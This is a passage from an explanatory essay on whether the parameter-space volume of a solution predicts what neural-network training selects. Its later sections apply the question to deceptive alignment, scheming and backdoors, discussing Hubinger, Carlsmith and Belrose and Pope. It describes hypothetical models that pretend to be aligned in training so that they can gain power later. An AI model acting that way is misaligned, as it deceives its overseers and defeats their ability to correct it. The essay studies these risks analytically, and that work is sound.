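The comparison also doesn't show that total volume predicts generalization better than local volume does, because the sharpness measure depends mainly on the steepest directions, whereas local volume depends on all of them. No study seems to have calculated both *P*(*f*) and local volume for the same networks.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, a later paper, grouped functions by complexity and combined each group's prior probability with how well its best functions fit the data. The result was close to the mix of complexities that SGD produced over 1,000 starting points and training sets. This supports using prior probabilities for whole groups of functions, but doesn't test how well they predict results for single networks.

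Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 from initial weights of different scales. With SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, test accuracy fell from 85.0 percent at the smallest scale to 58.6 percent at the largest, although training accuracy was above 99.5 percent throughout. The networks used batch normalization, so the scale should hardly affect the prior probability *P*(*f*) of drawing a given function at random. Training still found functions of very different quality at different scales, and the worse ones may have had a lower *P*(*f*), which Das and colleagues didn't calculate. With a well-tuned version of SGD, test accuracy was 94.2 percent and no longer depended on the scale.

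### Where the correlation holds

The sign of the correlation between local volume and generalization depends on how the networks differ:

| What differs between the networks | Networks with larger local volumes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training or poisoning, at the end of training | Generalize better |
| Batch size, or SAM compared with standard training | Generalize better |
| Random starting point | Sometimes generalize better, with a lot of noise |
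| ReLU or GELU units, on modular addition | No clear difference |
| Amount of correctly labeled image data | Generalize worse |
| Amount of correct data, for larger swiss roll and arithmetic datasets | Sometimes generalize better, but the differences are small |
| Stage of training, for Pythia and for networks that grok | Generalize worse |

The strongest evidence that networks with larger volumes generalize better comes from networks that researchers deliberately made to generalize poorly. Volume predicts accuracy much less well among networks that differ only in their starting point, which are closer to the range of networks that ordinary training could produce.

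Combining measures may explain generalization better than using one alone. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen pairs, each combining a measure of sharpness with a measure of complexity. Well-chosen pairs explained much of the variation in generalization in a range of settings, whereas earlier large studies had found only weak correlations for many single measures. The results depended substantially on how far the weights were moved to measure sharpness, and some failures remained that neither measure explained.

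## From measured volume to what training selects, including learned objectives

Even a perfect measurement of volume would not settle which network training produces, because training doesn't draw parameter settings at random. Scherlis and Belrose separate the two influences with an identity. Take two regions of parameter space, *A* and *B*, that both have low training loss but differ in some other way, such as performance on new data. Let *V*(*A*) be the chance that a random initialization lands in *A*, and *P*(*A*) the chance that training ends there. The average density *D*(*A*) is *P*(*A*)/*V*(*A*), or how many times likelier training is to end in *A* than a random draw is to land there. Then

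ln[*P*(*A*)/*P*(*B*)] = ln[*V*(*A*)/*V*(*B*)] + ln[*D*(*A*)/*D*(*B*)]

The first term on the right is the volume term and the second is the density term. Before training, every region has a density of 1, so the density term is zero. Any difference between training and a random draw appears in the density term.

The identity follows from the definition of *D*, so it holds for every training method and can't be evidence for the volume hypothesis. But it lets us calculate how strong a bias in training would have to be to outweigh volume. Suppose a random draw lands in *A* with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and in *B* with probability 10⁻¹²⁰⁰, but training ends in *A* only twice as often as in *B*. The volume term favors *A* by 200 orders of magnitude, so the density term must favor *B* by 199.7.

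Training a thousand networks can't reveal odds much longer than a thousand to one. If two kinds of network both appear among the thousand, either their volumes are nearly equal or the density term cancels almost all of the difference. These are total volumes, so the volume hypothesis can hold even if each minimum is small, as *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* points out.

### Versions of the volume hypothesis

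In the strongest version, training samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior. The probability density of ending at a parameter setting is then proportional to its density at initialization times exp(−*L*), where *L* is the training loss. Two regions with the same loss have the same average density, so their relative probabilities depend only on their volumes. Scherlis and Belrose consider this version useful for intuition but probably false for real networks.

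Under the basin volume hypothesis, the chance that training ends in a given low-loss region is proportional to that region's share of the initialization distribution. Training may still favor some parameter settings over others within a region. If "basin" meant a basin of attraction instead of a low-loss region, the hypothesis would be true of plain gradient descent by definition, because a basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which descent reaches the same minimum or set of minima.

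The weakest version requires only that the volume term be larger than the density term at the end of training. Volume then determines which of two outcomes is more likely, but not by how much. In the example above, if the density term favored *B* by 150 orders of magnitude, this version would still hold, and training would favor *A* by 50. Scherlis and Belrose find both weaker versions reasonable, but write that "more research is needed to confirm or refute" any specific one.

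The density term also depends on the optimizer. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that this could explain why Adam often generalizes worse than SGD. Adam partly corrects for how strongly each weight affects the network's outputs, which could undo some of the advantage that simple functions get from filling more parameter space.

### Equal volumes and unequal odds

A network with a single weight shows how the density term can determine the outcome. Suppose the weight's initial value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 10. The loss has minima at 0.5 and 5.5, with a peak between them at 1. At the chosen cutoff, the low-loss region around each minimum is 0.2 wide.

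A random draw lands in each region 2 percent of the time, so volume predicts even odds. But gradient descent with small steps moves downhill, reaching the first minimum from starting points between 0 and 1 and the second from those between 1 and 10, so the odds are one to nine. The average density is 0.1/0.02 = 5 in the first region and 0.9/0.02 = 45 in the second. The volume term is zero and the density term is −ln 9, or about −2.2, so even the most modest version of the hypothesis fails here.

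A factor of nine is small compared with the volume ratios in earlier sections, but differences in width between basins of attraction also multiply across dimensions. If one basin were nine times as wide as another in each of 1,000 directions, its volume would be larger by about 954 orders of magnitude. A large volume ratio therefore doesn't guarantee that the volume term dominates.

Volume may still be a good guide to what training selects. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues argue in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2021) that when low-loss regions differ in volume by many orders of magnitude, the larger regions probably also have larger basins of attraction. They present this as a heuristic, based partly on experience with energy landscapes in physics, and expect it to fail when the volumes are similar.

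### Inside a basin

Gradient descent also departs from Bayesian sampling within a single basin. In a quadratic bowl, it shrinks the distance from the minimum along each axis by a factor of e^(−λ*t*) after time *t* if the steps are very small, where λ is the curvature along that axis. Suppose the curvatures are 1 and 0.01 and the starting points have a standard deviation of 1 along both axes. At time 5, the standard deviation is 0.0067 along the steep axis and 0.95 along the flat one, a ratio of about 140. At time 10, the ratio is about 20,000. Under a Bayesian posterior, the ratio could never exceed 10, the square root of the ratio of the curvatures, however heavily the loss was weighted.

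Adding equal random noise in every direction would eventually correct this. But the noise in SGD is stronger along steep directions, so Scherlis and Belrose conclude that SGD doesn't converge to the posterior either.

Along a flat axis, where λ is zero, gradient descent never changes the weight, so the final distribution along that axis is the same as the initial one, as volume predicts. The departure from the volume prediction therefore matters most when two behaviors lie in the same basin but the loss is steeper around one than the other.

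### Training compared with random sampling

Mingard and colleagues tested how closely training follows total volume. They defined a network's function as the labels it gives to a small test set, usually 100 examples, and considered only networks that fit all the training data. Each task had two classes, so 100 test examples allow 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, different functions.

To estimate how likely training was to produce each function, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starting points and counted how often each function appeared. They usually stopped each run as soon as the network fit the training data. They also needed the probability of each function among random networks that fit the training data. Guess and check isn't feasible for training sets of 10,000 images, so they estimated this probability with infinite-width Gaussian processes.

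The main task was to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. With a million samples each from SGD and random sampling, the probabilities of the most common functions typically agreed to within a factor of ten. Both methods found 913 of the same functions, which accounted for 97.7 percent of the training runs and 99.96 percent of the random samples. A few dozen functions made up 90 percent of the probability under either method. Average test error was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for random sampling.

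Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations for clothing images, movie reviews and a small set of radar measurements, and for several optimizers and kinds of network. The match improved as they increased the number of training digits from 1,000 to 20,000. Pakman and colleagues later saw a similar trend in accuracy for binary networks.

Training and random sampling matched much less well when Mingard and colleagues randomized 20 percent of the training labels. Test error was 13.4 percent for training and 5.8 percent for random sampling. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3 percent of the random samples but only 24.3 percent of the training runs. Training thus found nearly all the high-volume functions, but most runs ended at other functions. This fits their heuristic, because wrong labels make the volumes of different functions more alike.

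Training settings affected test error even with correct labels. With Adam on the digits, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 images raised the test error from 1.13 to 2.67 percent. The volumes were the same, so the density term must have changed. Mingard and colleagues call such effects second-order. That description is fair when explaining why networks generalize at all, but the larger batch size still more than doubled the number of mistakes.

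Agreement across 10³⁰ possible functions is also easier to achieve than it sounds. Mingard and colleagues found that some test images were much harder than others and that mistakes on different images were nearly independent. The probability of a function is then roughly the product of a separate probability for each image. Two methods will agree about the common functions if both are accurate and tend to misclassify the same few images, which could happen for reasons other than volume. The experiment also can't test agreement on functions too rare to appear in a million training runs.

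### The infinite-width assumption

In the comments on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, one reader objects that the Gaussian processes leave out feature learning. In an infinitely wide network drawn at random, fitting the training data changes the distribution of the weights only in the last layer. The earlier layers stay random, so the network doesn't learn features, whereas networks trained by SGD do. The reader gives the example of a hidden unit that detects cars, which a Gaussian process could imitate only by combining a huge number of random features. Training and random sampling might therefore agree on easy tasks and differ on hard ones.

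One of the researchers replied that the Gaussian process is only a way to estimate volumes near the initialization. In this researcher's view, learning features lets a narrow network express a function that would otherwise need a much wider one, but does little to help the function generalize. The reader answered that some infinitely wide networks trained by SGD do learn features, which suggests that SGD and random sampling work by different mechanisms. The researcher called the view a conjecture that would need a rigorous comparison between finite networks trained both ways.

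Peleg and Hein later made such a comparison on a small scale by drawing finite networks directly, and SGD did much better than the random draws. They used far less training data than Mingard and colleagues, so the two results don't contradict each other. But the close match on 10,000 images still depends on an approximation that nobody can check by drawing networks of that kind at random.

### Measuring the starting region

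Scherlis and Belrose propose measuring the probability of a trained behavior more directly. They would measure the region around the network's starting point from which training leads to the same behavior, rather than the region around the trained network. The probability that training produces the behavior is the size of the full set of such starting points under the initialization distribution. Comparing this probability with the volume of the region around the trained network would give the density term.

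Applying their usual method to the starting region would require a complete training run for every point tested. Most of those runs could be avoided with the training Jacobian, a matrix of how much each final weight changes when each initial weight changes slightly. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, calculated it for the 4,810-parameter digit network by differentiating through all 25 passes of training.

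The matrix turns a small ball of starting points into an ellipsoid of trained networks. Its singular values are the factors by which training stretches or shrinks the ball along different directions:

- About 500 are above 1, some by orders of magnitude, so training magnifies small differences between starting points.
- About 3,000 are extremely close to 1. Training leaves differences along these directions, which Belrose and Scherlis call the bulk, almost unchanged.
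- About 750 are below 1, so training partly cancels the differences.

If the matrix describes training accurately, the starting region's volume is the final region's volume divided by the product of all the singular values. For example, if training stretched 500 directions tenfold, halved 750 others and left the rest alone, the starting region would be smaller than the final one by 500 − 226 = 274 orders of magnitude.

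The approximation correctly predicted the effect of changes up to a length of 1,000 along a typical bulk direction, but it broke down somewhere between 0.1 and 1 along the most strongly magnified direction. A matrix calculated at one starting point also can't be used to find separate starting regions that lead to the same behavior, so the volume would still be local. For Pythia 31M, the matrix would have about 10¹⁵ entries. Belrose and Scherlis suggest that randomized methods might make larger networks manageable.

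The bulk matters for how networks behave on unfamiliar inputs. Changing a trained digit network along bulk directions had almost no effect on its answers to ordinary test images, but a much larger effect on its answers to images of random noise or with inverted colors. Two different starting points gave similar bulks, as did training on shuffled labels, but training on random noise left almost no bulk. Since training leaves these directions alone, behaviors that differ only along them should appear in proportion to their volume. It is unknown whether different objectives ever differ only along these directions, and leftover random weights seem unlikely to produce a coherent objective by themselves.

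### What an argument about objectives needs

To predict which objective a network will learn, researchers would first have to define each region by objective instead of loss. A region defined by loss, or by KL divergence on training episodes, can include both the simulated mouse that seeks the cheese and the one that seeks the corner. Measuring the divergence on episodes where the cheese is not in the corner would separate them. To distinguish a model that only pretends to have the intended goal from one that has it, researchers would need situations in which the first would stop pretending, and they may not know any.

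Neither Scherlis and Belrose nor *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* measured networks with different goals or with backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off. Scherlis and Belrose hope their estimators can "eventually be useful for detecting backdoors, scheming, or other unwanted hidden behavior".

Poisoned networks are the closest substitute, but their volumes may be small because they store extra labels. A network with a backdoor also has to store something extra. A mouse that seeks the corner does not, and its objective may even be simpler than the intended one.

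The argument also depends on the total volume of each objective, including all its copies and every internal way of pursuing it. Experiments that measured total volume have grouped networks by accuracy or by labels on a small test set, and the estimators that work on language models measure only local volume.

The difference in volume between two objectives could easily be smaller than the measurement error. If one objective takes 1,000 more bits to specify than another, their volumes differ by 301 orders of magnitude. For Pythia 31M, a 1 percent error in the radius changes the estimated volume by 134,000 orders of magnitude. Errors might largely cancel between two similar networks, but nobody has shown that they do.

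The choice of reference measure is less arbitrary here than in a general comparison of volumes. The identity uses the distribution from which training starts, so that is the right one for predicting what training selects. For a language model trained in several stages, the relevant distribution changes at each stage. Fine-tuning starts from an already trained network, so volumes under the original random initialization don't describe which networks it is likely to produce.

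Finally, training has to select by volume, at least roughly. Mingard and colleagues' results support this for ordinary image and text classification with plenty of data. Their results with wrong labels, and the advantage of gradient descent over random draws on small datasets, show that the density term can be large. None of these experiments measured that term for learned objectives.

Researchers could test this directly in a small simulated world. They could train the mouse from many random starting points, with the cheese always in the corner, then count how many trained networks seek the cheese and how many seek the corner. They could also estimate the total volume of each kind by drawing random networks. The counts would give the left side of the identity, and the volumes would give the first term on the right. Subtracting the volume term from the left side would give the density term.

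### Counting goals and counting parameter settings

Hubinger's talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, treats the density term as a question of path dependence. If path dependence is high, the order in which a network acquires its abilities affects the result, and similar training runs can produce very different models. Hubinger's evidence for this includes copies of the language model BERT that generalized differently after training on the same data. If path dependence is low, each training run finds much the same simple solution. Hubinger leans slightly toward low path dependence, partly because of Mingard and colleagues' results.

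Mingard and colleagues compared how likely each method was to produce a particular list of labels on at most 100 test examples. The talk instead describes the results as comparing how likely each method was to produce a particular set of final weights. Hubinger himself says that a deceptive model and an aligned one behave identically in training. The two could therefore give the same labels and count as the same function, so the experiment doesn't show whether training selects between them by volume.

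Hubinger compares models to people who follow the Bible. Some share God's values, some study the text because they care about it, and some, like Blaise Pascal, follow it for what they expect to gain. *How likely are malign priors over objectives*, an unfinished draft that collects such arguments, quotes the conclusion that "there's more Pascals than there are the others". A Pascal would therefore probably take fewer bits to specify. If those bits are constraints on the weights, this is an argument about volume, because each bit left free doubles the number of possible weight settings. But nobody has counted the bits a real network would need for any of these goals.

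Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned so that it can gain power later, uses two counting arguments. In the strict version, many more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behavior, so training should, other things equal, select a schemer. The hazy version relies only on there being "lots of ways" to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a reason training would avoid it. Carlsmith prefers the hazy version but calls it "not especially principled". He also considers arguments that depend on the path training takes, such as whether a goal that leads to scheming lies close to where the model already is, and these concern the density in the identity.

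Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both versions. (Nora Belrose also worked on the volume estimator.) They show that the same reasoning would predict that networks never generalize. In their example, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. About 10^430,096,561 ways of assigning sums to all possible pairs of numbers agree with those examples, and nearly all of them get most other sums wrong, yet networks trained on such tasks generalize. Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to treating every possibility as equally likely, and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

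Hubinger replied that a sound argument has to count parameter settings, not functions. He is right about the addition example. Simple functions can have far more settings than complicated ones, so volume could favor correct addition even though it is one function among an enormous number. But the same point weakens any argument that only counts goals, because it ignores how many parameter settings produce each goal.

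Commenters on the essay disagreed about whether the weighting helps. One asked what the counting still adds if simpler goals get more weight. Another answered that simplicity and counting are two aspects of the same thing, because a simple specification leaves more bits free. The first commenter pointed to an experiment in which a game-playing network learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin that was always at the right edge. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training episodes fixed the problem, which suggests that a little data can rule out many unintended goals. This fix works only if the unintended goal leads to different behavior in training. The second commenter argued that a model that understands its situation and pretends to be aligned would pass those episodes whatever its goal.

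*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, criticizes the choice of measure. It uses Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a point along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint. Likewise, the share of goals that are friendly depends on how we describe the space of goals.

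A commenter objected that friendly goals would fill a tiny share under almost any reasonable measure. The post's author replied that only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. In terms of the identity, selection can make the density term large enough to outweigh the volume term. Using the initialization distribution settles which measure to use, but it leaves open whether training favors friendly goals as strongly as evolution favors legs.
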